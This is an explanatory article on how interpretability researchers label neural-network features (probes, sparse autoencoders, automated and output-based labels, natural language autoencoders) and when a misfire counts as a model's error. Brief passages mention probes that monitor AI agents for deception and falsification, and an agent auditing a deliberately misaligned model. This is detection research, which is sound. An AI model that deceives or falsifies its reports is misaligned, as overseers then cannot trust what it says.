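# How neural network features are given meanings, and when a misfire is an error

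## What is a feature, and what counts as a misfire?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Its designers choose the layout of the layers and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, often billions of them, that connect the units. Nobody decides in advance what any one unit will respond to. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research in which researchers look inside trained networks to try to work out what their parts do.

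Much of the work of interpreting neural networks involves finding parts, called features, that respond to something recognisable and giving each a short description, or label, such as "curve", "Arabic script" or "horse". Sooner or later, a feature labelled "horse" will respond to something that is not a horse. The label may be poor, or the network may have made a mistake. To tell which, we need to know what a feature is and how researchers interpret it.

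### Activations, neurons and directions

When a network processes an input, each of its units (neurons) computes a number, called the neuron's activation. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a list, which researchers also call an activation. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one such list for every token.

A list of *n* numbers also marks a point in an *n*-dimensional space, called the activation space. Each neuron is one axis of that space (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*). The space also has many other directions, one of which could combine a large amount of neuron 4 with a little of neuron 9 and a negative amount of neuron 30.

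Interpretability researchers became interested in these slanting directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In some parts of a network, the neuron axes are special because the network applies a separate operation to each neuron's number. Elsewhere, no operation singles them out, so a neuron is no more natural a unit than any other direction. The main example is the residual stream, the running total to which a language model's layers add their results. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats it as a useful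 approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

### Two ways to read an activation

A linear probe starts from a concept that the researcher has already chosen. She collects pictures with and without horses, runs them through the network, records the activation of one layer for each picture, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. For a yes-or-no concept the classifier is a weighted sum:

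$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the activations of the layer's *n* neurons. Training finds the weights $w_1$ to $w_n$, which together make up a direction in activation space. The constant $b$ shifts the score $s$ up or down. The probe fires when $s$ passes a threshold, often zero.

Suppose a toy layer has three neurons, and a horse probe has weights 0.5, −1 and 1 and a constant of −1. A picture of a horse produces the activation (2, 0, 1), so the score is 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the probe fires. A picture of a cow in daylight produces (0.2, 1.5, 0.4), so the score is −2 and the probe does not fire.

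If a probe sorts pictures well, the activation carries information about horses, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues add that a probe can also succeed by detecting something that is merely correlated with the concept, such as a word's frequency when the concept is its part of speech.

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), nobody chooses the concepts beforehand. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a small number of active units. Researchers call its units latents. It works in two steps, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives in essentially this form:

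$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation, the encoder, multiplies the activation $\mathbf{h}$ (a list of *n* numbers) by $W_{\text{enc}}$ (a table of weights with *m* rows and *n* columns), then adds a list of *m* constants, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$. The function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result is $\mathbf{z}$, a list of *m* numbers, one for each latent. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies $\mathbf{z}$ by $W_{\text{dec}}$, which has *n* rows and *m* columns, and adds *n* constants, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, to get $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, the rebuilt activation. Usually *m* is much larger than *n*. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

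Each row of the encoder works like a probe. It computes a weighted sum of the neurons, and the latent fires if the result is above zero. Each column of the decoder is a direction that the latent adds to the rebuilt activation, scaled by the latent's value. Each latent therefore has a direction for reading and a direction for writing, which may differ.

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a very large number of activations (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues):

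$$L = \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term adds up the squared differences between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term adds up the values of all the latents and multiplies the sum by $\lambda$, a number the researcher picks. A latent therefore stays at zero unless it lowers the left-hand term by more than it raises the right-hand one. Training could shrink the right-hand term without setting more latents to zero, by scaling every latent down and every decoder column up, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one.

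The penalty on activity also lowers the values of latents that should be strongly active, and partly for this reason the version above now serves mainly as a baseline, according to Barez and colleagues. Newer designs limit activity in other ways. A Top-k SAE keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

The loss has no term for horses or any other concept, and none for what the model later does with the activation. The latents have no names when training ends, and people or other language models label them afterward.

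### The component and what it stands for

The forum post *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* calls "feature" probably the most debated core concept in mechanistic interpretability. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of larger circuits among the things called features.

Researchers also disagree about what a component must do to count as a feature. For Barez and colleagues, a feature must both predict the presence of its concept and causally affect the model's behaviour in matters that concern the concept. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, call any unit of an SAE a feature and then ask whether it matches a human concept. If a latent labelled "horse" turns out to have little to do with horses, it was never a horse feature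 under the stricter definition, but under the looser one it is still a feature, with a bad label. The looser definition is better suited to studying misfires because researchers can identify a feature before deciding what it stands for. In this sense, a feature is any neuron, direction or latent that researchers try to interpret, and a concept is a property of inputs or of the world, such as being a horse, that the feature may stand for.

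A worse confusion arises when people use "feature" for the property as well. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (Williams, 2024), a post by a philosopher of cognitive science, collects examples from well-known papers. Olah and colleagues use the word both ways in a 2020 paper on image classifiers. They write that "early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", where the features are inside the network, but they also describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features are in the picture.

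Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space and the content might be *horse*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that this distinction splits one muddled question into two: what a model represents, and which of its parts carry which contents.

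A label is a researcher's guess at the content, put into words, and is distinct from both the content and the vehicle. The guess can be wrong even when the network works properly.

### A horse feature and a cow at night

In a standard example from philosophy, someone looks out of the window at night, sees a cow, and takes it for a horse. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for interpretability researchers, applies this example to a neural network. Suppose an image network has an internal direction for horses, and someone feeds it a picture of a cow in the dark. The horse direction activates, and the network processes the picture as it would a picture of a horse.

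The toy probe shows how this might happen. A dark picture hides the markings that would have raised the second neuron's activation, so the cow now produces the activation (1, 0.2, 0.9). The score is 0.2, just above zero, so the probe fires.

A misfire is a firing on an input that the feature's label does not cover, whatever the explanation proves to be. The cow at night is a misfire of a feature with the label "horse". The opposite case is a missed firing, in which a horse is present and the feature stays silent. Imagine testing a horse feature on 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show horses:

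| | Feature fires | Feature stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Horse in the picture | 60 | 40 (missed firings) |
| No horse in the picture | 20 (misfires) | 9,880 |

Precision is the share of a feature's firings that fall on inputs covered by its label, here 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of inputs covered by the label on which the feature fires, here 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent. Bricken and colleagues call precision "specificity", but in medical statistics specificity is the share of negative cases that test negative. By the medical definition, the horse feature scores 99.8 per cent even though 20 of its 80 firings are misfires, so precision is more informative when a concept is rare.

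Both quantities depend on how strong an activation must be to count as a firing. One latent that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in their data. Of the tokens on which the latent is active at all, 81 per cent are Arabic script. That share is 25 per cent where the latent is barely active and 98 per cent where its activation is above 5.

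A higher threshold gets rid of misfires but also reduces sensitivity, sometimes sharply. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use software tools, a probe for falsification scored 0.979 at ranking cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the records that contained falsification. When the threshold allowed false alarms on only 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent.

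The scores also depend on the wording of the label. Suppose that 15 of the horse feature's 20 misfires are cows at night, and that the collection contains 20 such cows in all. If a researcher changes the label to "horse, or cow at night", precision rises from 75 to 94 per cent and sensitivity from 60 to 62.5 per cent, although the network has not changed. Better scores are therefore not enough to tell whether the new label describes the feature's meaning or merely includes the network's mistakes. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor.

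Researchers can check a feature's firings directly when the data is artificial. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores SAE latents on activations built from known components, so each firing can be compared with the components actually present. In a language model, the true components are unknown, so researchers have to judge firings against the feature's label instead.

### Four explanations of a misfire

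The label may be wrong or too narrow. Perhaps the feature responds to the outline of any large four-legged animal, and the researcher who named it happened to look at pictures of horses. Labels are prone to this mistake because, as Ronge and colleagues stress, the usual automated method for SAEs derives them only from the texts that activate a feature and ignores how the feature affects the model's behaviour. If this happened with the cow, the network made no error, and a better label removes the misfire.

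A feature may also have several meanings, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. No broader description naturally covers both, and if the label mentions only one, responses to the other will count as misfires. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

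A third possibility is that the tool distorts what the model does. Neurons are part of the model, but SAE latents are learned approximations of the model, as Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) note in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. An SAE latent might fire on the cow even though nothing in the model's own processing treats the cow as a horse. Probes can mislead in a similar way. If most of the horses in the training pictures stood in dim fields, the probe may have learned to detect dimness. Tian and colleagues also note that when an SAE latent and its label disagree, it is hard to tell whether the description or the latent is poor.

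Finally, the model may be mistaken. The feature does stand for horses, as its label says, and the tool reads it faithfully, but the network has represented a horse where there is a cow. In the dialogue's terms, such a feature would look polysemantic to anyone who studied only what activates it, although it has a single meaning and is sometimes wrong. This is the only case in which the misfire is the model's error, because it is the only one in which the content of the model's internal state doesn't match the input.

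These explanations can both be true, since a feature may have a careless label and also respond wrongly to dark pictures. But they call for different responses. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, note that probes for deception also fire on responses that are not deceptive, and someone who monitors a model with such a probe needs to know whether to fix the probe or investigate the model. Similarly, explaining an output by saying that the model mistook a cow for a horse is correct only if the model was actually mistaken.

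## How do researchers give a feature its label?

To label a feature, a researcher usually starts by running a large collection of text through the model, recording how strongly the feature activates on each token, and sorting the passages by activation. She then reads the passages with the strongest activations and writes down what they have in common as the label, which is still only a hypothesis at this point.

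### The Arabic-script feature

In an early and unusually thorough test of such a hypothesis, Bricken and colleagues studied a latent in a one-layer language model that fired on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu text. These languages share a script, so the researchers proposed that the latent stood for the script rather than any one language. They broke this proposal into testable claims: the latent should have high precision and sensitivity for Arabic script, and it should affect the model's output in a way that fits the label.

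Measuring precision and sensitivity requires a way of recognising Arabic script that doesn't rely on the latent. The researchers gave each token a score:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

Here $P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})$ is how often the token $s$ occurs in Arabic-script text, and $P(s)$ is how often it occurs in the data as a whole. A token scores 0 if it is equally common in both. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the data, so a token that occurs only in Arabic-script text is about 770 times as common there as in the data overall, and scores about 6.6 with natural logarithms. The score is easy to estimate because Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters on computers.

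The latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with this test over 40 million tokens. Missed firings partly explain why the correlation was not higher. In a random sample of text, the latent did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", but another Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the latent typically fires only on the last. "Arabic script" is a good but inexact label for the latent, because several latents together cover the script.

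Bricken and colleagues tested the latent's effect on the output by subtracting its contribution from the activation and running the rest of the model. Predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse, while the prediction of a full stop, which other scripts also use, improved. They also gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 to continue while holding the latent at its highest observed value, and the change in the output again fitted the label. An SAE isn't trained on the model's outputs, so these results are independent evidence that the latent reflects something the model uses and not just a pattern in the data. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a very similar latent, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

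The tests can be wrong too. Another latent fired on DNA sequences, which appear in text as long strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The score for DNA missed sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or gaps, so it counted the latent's correct firings on them as misfires.

Bricken and colleagues chose these features partly because the concepts were easy to define by the characters in the text. They point out that it would be hard to write a simple formula for most features, such as one for text about fantasy games. The procedure is also slow, and newer SAEs can have millions of latents.

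### Automated labelling

Language models now do most of the reading. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label the neurons of the older model GPT-2 in 2023, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to SAEs at a cost of about $200 per million latents. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model and the SAE, and record the activations of every latent.
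2. For each latent, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires.
3. Put double angle brackets around the tokens on which it fires, and list their activations after the passage.
4. Give the passages to a language model, with instructions to describe briefly the pattern they share.

In one of the worked examples in the instructions, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

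Some of the instructions affect which misfires turn up later. The labelling model is allowed to ignore uninformative examples, and it must not list several possible interpretations. If a latent responds to two unrelated things, these rules make its label more likely to name only one of them or to be vague enough to cover both. A latent that never fires in the sample gets no label, which was the case for 15 per cent of the about 131,000 latents in one SAE.

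The choice of passages matters more. Many pipelines use only the passages that activate a latent most strongly, which tends to produce narrow labels. For one latent, these passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When Paulo and colleagues drew passages from the whole range of activations, the new label also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the heroine of a television series. A language model judging whether the latent would fire on a passage was right 74 per cent of the time with the narrow label and 93 per cent with the broad one.

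A wider sample can also hide the pattern. The passages that activated another latent most strongly were plainly about food, often leftovers. Given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, the labelling model instead described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. Accuracy fell from 89 to 54 per cent, which is little better than guessing.

The horse feature's label could depend on which examples are sampled. If its strongest examples are all horses in daylight, and the cows at night are among the weaker ones, sampling only the strongest gives the label "horse" and makes the cows misfires. Sampling from the whole range might give "horses, and large animals in the dark", in which case the cows aren't misfires. Neither procedure includes a step for deciding whether the cows belong to the feature's meaning. The same problem arises with "Buffy",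 where the broad label predicts the latent's firings better, but the latent might still stand for buffers and respond to Buffy because the words look alike.

### Adding examples on which the feature is silent

Some pipelines include passages in which a feature is inactive, because passages in which it fires cannot by themselves show where it stops firing. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) sort documents into bins by a latent's highest activation in each document, and add a bin of documents in which it does not fire. They then show a language model ten documents drawn from across the bins, and the model writes a description of the latent in at most 20 words.

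Documents that don't activate a latent help to rule out labels that are far too broad, but randomly chosen ones are weak evidence about finer distinctions. Suppose a latent fires on the word "bank" only when the text is about rivers. A sentence about a savings bank would help the labelling model choose between "the word 'bank'" and "river banks", but a random document is unlikely to contain the word at all. As Paulo and colleagues note, most latents are active in less than 0.1 per cent of the data, which makes such near-misses rare in a random sample. They suggest looking for near-misses among the passages that activate latents with similar decoder directions.

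Another solution is to write the near-misses. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an agent (a language model that works through a task in several steps) runs small experiments on a latent. It reads the ten passages that activate the latent most strongly and proposes four labels. For each label, it writes a text that should activate the latent, runs the text through the model and the SAE, and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or revises the label, or tries another text.

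One latent had the label "English negative contractions" on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. When the agent tested it, the latent fired on the ending of "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". Another latent, for locks in computer code, which keep two processes from changing the same data at once, fired on examples from several programming languages but did not fire on text about a man turning the lock on a door.

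Han and colleagues compared the agent's labels with Neuronpedia's for latents from 12 layers of three models. In every layer, texts written from the agent's labels activated the latents more reliably, although success varied widely. The agent's labels were only slightly better at predicting activations on new text, and in one layer they were no better. The comparison does not show how much the near-misses contributed, because the agent also considers several labels at once and revises them.

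An agent can test only the alternatives it thinks of, and its first ideas come from the passages that activate the latent most strongly. It may also include a misfire in the label. For example, the final label for the "can't" latent mentions "occasional spillover". The label for a latent that detects the word "terrestrial" adds that it fires weakly on "aquatic" when the two words appear in the same list. This detail is useful, but we can't tell from it whether "aquatic" is part of what the latent represents or whether the latent fires on it only because "terrestrial" is nearby.

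### Labels from effects

All of these labels describe what turns a feature on. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, instead derive labels from what a feature does to the model's output. The simpler of their two methods, VocabProj, uses the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation into a score for every token that could come next. They apply this step directly to the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$, which for an SAE latent is its column of the decoder:

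$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model normally applies at this point, and $W_U$ is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, $\mathbf{w}$, has one number per token. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest numbers and suppresses those with the lowest. A language model reads the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens and writes a label.

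Unlike VocabProj, the second method, TokenChange, includes what the later layers do with the feature. The researchers run the model on 32 random snippets of text, hold the feature at a high value, and record which tokens' scores change most.

A label based on the inputs that activate a feature can differ greatly from one based on the feature's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but when they amplify it, the model produces words related to war. They conclude that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A firing on a sentence about rival banks would be a misfire if the feature were labelled "war", but correct if it were labelled "business competition".

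The researchers compared input-based and output-based labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both input and output tests. In 41 cases the labels were similar. In 23 the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one, and in another 23 the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. Overall, input-based labels were better at predicting what activates a feature, output-based labels were usually better at predicting its effects, and combined labels generally did best on both.

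Some features may have no good input label. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, and those places have little else in common. Someone labeling it from its inputs would see unrelated passages and might conclude that it had many meanings.

Output labels can also help researchers find inputs that make a latent fire when a search of existing text found none. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that Neuronpedia listed as never firing and wrote inputs based on the tokens those latents promote or suppress. In the residual stream, 62 per cent of these latents fired on at least one such input, compared with 9 per cent of latents trained on another part of the model.

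The main weakness of output labels is that they depend on the model's vocabulary. For example, a feature that tracks a token's position in the text may not promote any particular word.

### Labels from weights

VocabProj needs no text, only the model's weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply the same approach to the input side as well. A language model begins by looking up each token in a table, $W_E$, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Liu and Deng multiply this table by the latent's row of encoder weights, $\mathbf{e}$:

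$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} = W_E\,\mathbf{e}$$

A token with a high score points in the direction the latent reads, so it tends to switch the latent on. Each latent now has one list of tokens that tend to switch it on and another of tokens it promotes. Liu and Deng count a list as meaningful if its top tokens have similar spellings, the model represents them in similar ways, and a few tokens score well above the rest.

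By this standard, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma models had meaningful output lists, averaged over the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents in the early layers had such lists, but more than half of those in the last layer did. Meaningful input lists became rarer with depth and had nearly vanished after the first third of the model. The shares depend on the cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, but many latents get no label this way, perhaps because they respond to context or serve a function inside the model that no short list of words captures.

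The output lists reflect what the model does. Liu and Deng paired latents that had a meaningful list with comparable latents that did not, and set each latent to zero. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model, this changed the top token's score more for the latent with the meaningful list. The experiment cannot check the input lists, because it changes a latent's output and not its input.

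Even a meaningful list of top tokens may fit more than one label. The top tokens for one latent include "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". The latent might stand for trust, or for the question of whether to trust someone. If it fires on a passage about suspicion, that is a misfire only under the first label.

### Why a probe is different

A researcher chooses a probe's label before training it, when she picks a concept and sorts the training examples by it. If she sorts pictures by whether they contain a horse, she can call the result a horse probe without looking at what activates it.

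The label therefore names what the researcher wanted the probe to detect, but what the probe detects depends on the examples, including the negative ones. If every picture without a horse shows furniture, a direction for animals would pass the test perfectly, and the resulting "horse probe" would also fire on cows. If the negative pictures show cows, donkeys and zebras, training has to find something more specific. These pictures serve the same purpose as near-misses in automated labelling, except that they shape the feature itself and not just its description. Probes for truth or deception are also labelled according to how someone sorted a set of statements or conversations.

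This changes how people respond to a misfire. When a latent fires on something unexpected, a researcher can reasonably conclude that the label was a bad guess and write a new one. If a horse probe misfires, she is more likely to conclude that the probe is faulty and collect better training data, because she still wants to detect horses. She could also study the inputs that activate the probe, as she would with a latent, and might find that "large animal" is a better label.

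Researchers working with SAEs can also start from a concept and search for latents that are active when it is present. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *SAEVerbalizer* that this approach depends on which concepts people think to look for and how they define them, so it cannot label a whole SAE.

### Training a model to describe latents

Meng and colleagues themselves train a language model to produce a label directly from a latent's decoder direction, without any examples of text that activates it. They give the model a fixed prompt that calls for a description and, partway through the network, add the direction to the activations of some of the prompt's tokens:

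$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is a token's original activation, $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the direction scaled to length one, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations at those tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, normally 0.2. Before training, another language model removes labels that are vague or fit the latent's examples badly. Training then adjusts only the later layers, so that the model responds to each direction with the latent's label from Neuronpedia.

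After training on 48,000 latents, the largest version gave descriptions that agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52 per cent of new latents that met the training standard, up from under 2 per cent before training. Agreement was much lower for smaller models and for later layers. The trained model also worked on a second SAE for the same layer, even though it had not been trained on that SAE.

Meng and colleagues stress that agreement with Neuronpedia does not prove that a description is correct, and the model may have learned Neuronpedia's mistakes. When the two disagree, the new method's description is sometimes better. For example, Neuronpedia labelled one latent "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model described it as "forever", and the latent's strongest activations were all on that word.

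A description can be readable even when there is nothing for it to describe. When Meng and colleagues reversed the direction of a latent for "lessons learned", the model described it as "lesson plan". They take such results as a sign that the model is sensitive to how meaning varies with direction. But the latent can never be negative, so the description "lesson plan" doesn't correspond to any firing of it.

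A related project, *SAEExplainer* (2026), uses the latents' activations to guide training, which provides a check beyond existing labels. It corrected the label "third-person singular verbs", which Neuronpedia had given to a latent that responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Sentences written to fit the old label did not activate the latent.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders go further and describe a whole activation, without first dividing it into features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. The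 quantity to minimise is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbaliser's text and $R(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. It writes descriptions, each of which earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

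$L$ does not require the text to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from untouched copies of the model, some runs ended in garbled text. So they first have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then train both models on these guesses. After this stage, the reconstructions typically account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning raises this to 60 to 80 per cent.

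The descriptions can reveal things that affect the model's behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, an AI agent with access to these descriptions could work out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, without seeing that model's training data.

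But many of the details in these descriptions are made up. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a replication published on the AI Alignment Forum, in the descriptions for Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and they advise reading the descriptions for themes.

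The replication also shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct well from descriptions that are mostly false. Researchers trained autoencoders on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and in one run they had Claude supply false guesses for the first stage. The finished autoencoder accounted for 68 per cent of the variation, against 70 per cent for one that started from honest guesses, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were false. Even with honest guesses, the share of true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning. Reconstruction probably stays good partly because the descriptions nearly always quote the last token correctly, and that token carries much of the information the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder that started from guesses about the last token alone reached 67 per cent. These experiments used a small model and little data, and the descriptions for Opus 4.6 were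 considerably more accurate, but in both cases the training rewards reconstruction and not truth.

The shares of true and false claims come from comparing the descriptions with the input text, which is a poor test when the model itself is mistaken. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of one such conversation repeatedly identified the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the text contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. Anyone who had checked the descriptions only against the prompt would probably have attributed the model's mistake to the verbaliser.

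## How well does a label predict when the feature fires?

A good label should predict what a feature does on inputs that were not used to write the label. To test this, researchers give the label to a judge, usually a language model, which predicts where the feature fires in new text. They score the label by how well these predictions match the feature's actual behavior, and papers often average such scores to compare SAEs.

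### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 label GPT-2's neurons in 2023, scored their labels by simulation. The judge reads the label and a passage and estimates the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

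Here $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the estimate, and the bars mark averages over all tokens in the test. The score is 1 if the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if the judge is guessing.

Estimating a number for every token is expensive, so simulation tests tend to use few passages. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers. They argue that this loses little, because an SAE latent is silent on nearly all text and most of what there is to predict is whether it fires at all. In detection, the judge reads a passage and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the passage has marks around some tokens, and the judge decides whether these are tokens on which the feature fires. One common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy:

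$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of activating passages accepted} + \text{share of silent passages rejected})$$

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing on SAE latents in a small Llama model. These scores are typical, and guessing would give 0.5.

A label can do well on one test and badly on another. Suppose a latent fires on the word "the" in legal documents, but its label is only "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, the judge checks whether the marks are on "the" and is nearly always right. In detection, almost every passage contains the word, so the judge accepts almost everything and scores about 0.5. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted passages, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation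 and 0.59 with detection.

All three tests start from the feature's activations. In other tests, a researcher starts from the label, collects or writes texts that it covers, and checks whether the feature fires on them. The starting point largely determines which failures a test can detect. If a horse feature fires on a passage about a cow, a detection judge given the label "horse" rejects the passage, and the score drops. But if the feature doesn't fire on a passage about a horse, the detection test catches this only if that passage is in its sample of silent passages, and a random sample will rarely include one about a horse.

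| Test | Can it reveal misfires? | Can it reveal missed firings? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only those in a small sample, which favours strong firings | Rarely |
| Detection | Yes, if the sample includes weak firings | Rarely, unless the silent passages resemble the concept |
| Fuzzing | Yes, and it can show which token is responsible | Rarely |
| Texts that fit the label | No | Yes |

### Rare concepts

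A test that starts from the label can also measure misfires if it includes texts that the label does not cover. The result then depends heavily on how many of those texts the test includes.

Suppose a feature fires on 95 per cent of texts about horses and on 1 per cent of other texts. A researcher tests it on 1,000 texts of each kind. It fires on 950 horse texts and 10 others, so its precision is 950 out of 960, or about 99 per cent. If she instead tests it on a million ordinary texts, of which 1,000 are about horses, it fires on 950 of the horse texts and 9,990 of the others. Its precision falls to 950 out of 10,940, or about 9 per cent, although the feature is the same.

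In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of texts that are about horses, $s$ is the feature's sensitivity, and $f$ is the share of other texts on which it fires. When $p$ is small, $f$ has to be tiny. To reach a precision of 90 per cent in the ordinary corpus, the feature could fire on only about one in 9,500 of the other texts. A test with 1,000 such texts is too small to tell whether it does.

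Even with a judge who applies the label "horse" perfectly, this feature's detection score depends on which firings are tested. If the activating passages are a random sample of the feature's firings in the ordinary corpus, 91 per cent of them are not about horses, and the judge rejects them. She also rejects nearly all the silent passages, so balanced accuracy is about 0.54. If the test uses only the strongest firings, and these all happen to be about horses, the score is close to 1.

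Strong firings usually fit the label better, as with the Arabic-script latent. Raising the threshold for what counts as a firing lowers both $s$ and $f$, and precision improves if $f$ falls by a larger factor. If the horse feature fires strongly on 60 per cent of horse texts but only one in 10,000 others, the precision of its strong firings is 86 per cent.

Paulo and colleagues measured how well labels predict firings of different strengths by testing each label on ten passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Judges were less accurate on weaker firings. Their accuracy dropped most steeply with labels written from the strongest examples, although these labels were the best for ruling out passages where the feature did not fire. The drop would not have shown up in a test that used only strong firings, as many tests do.

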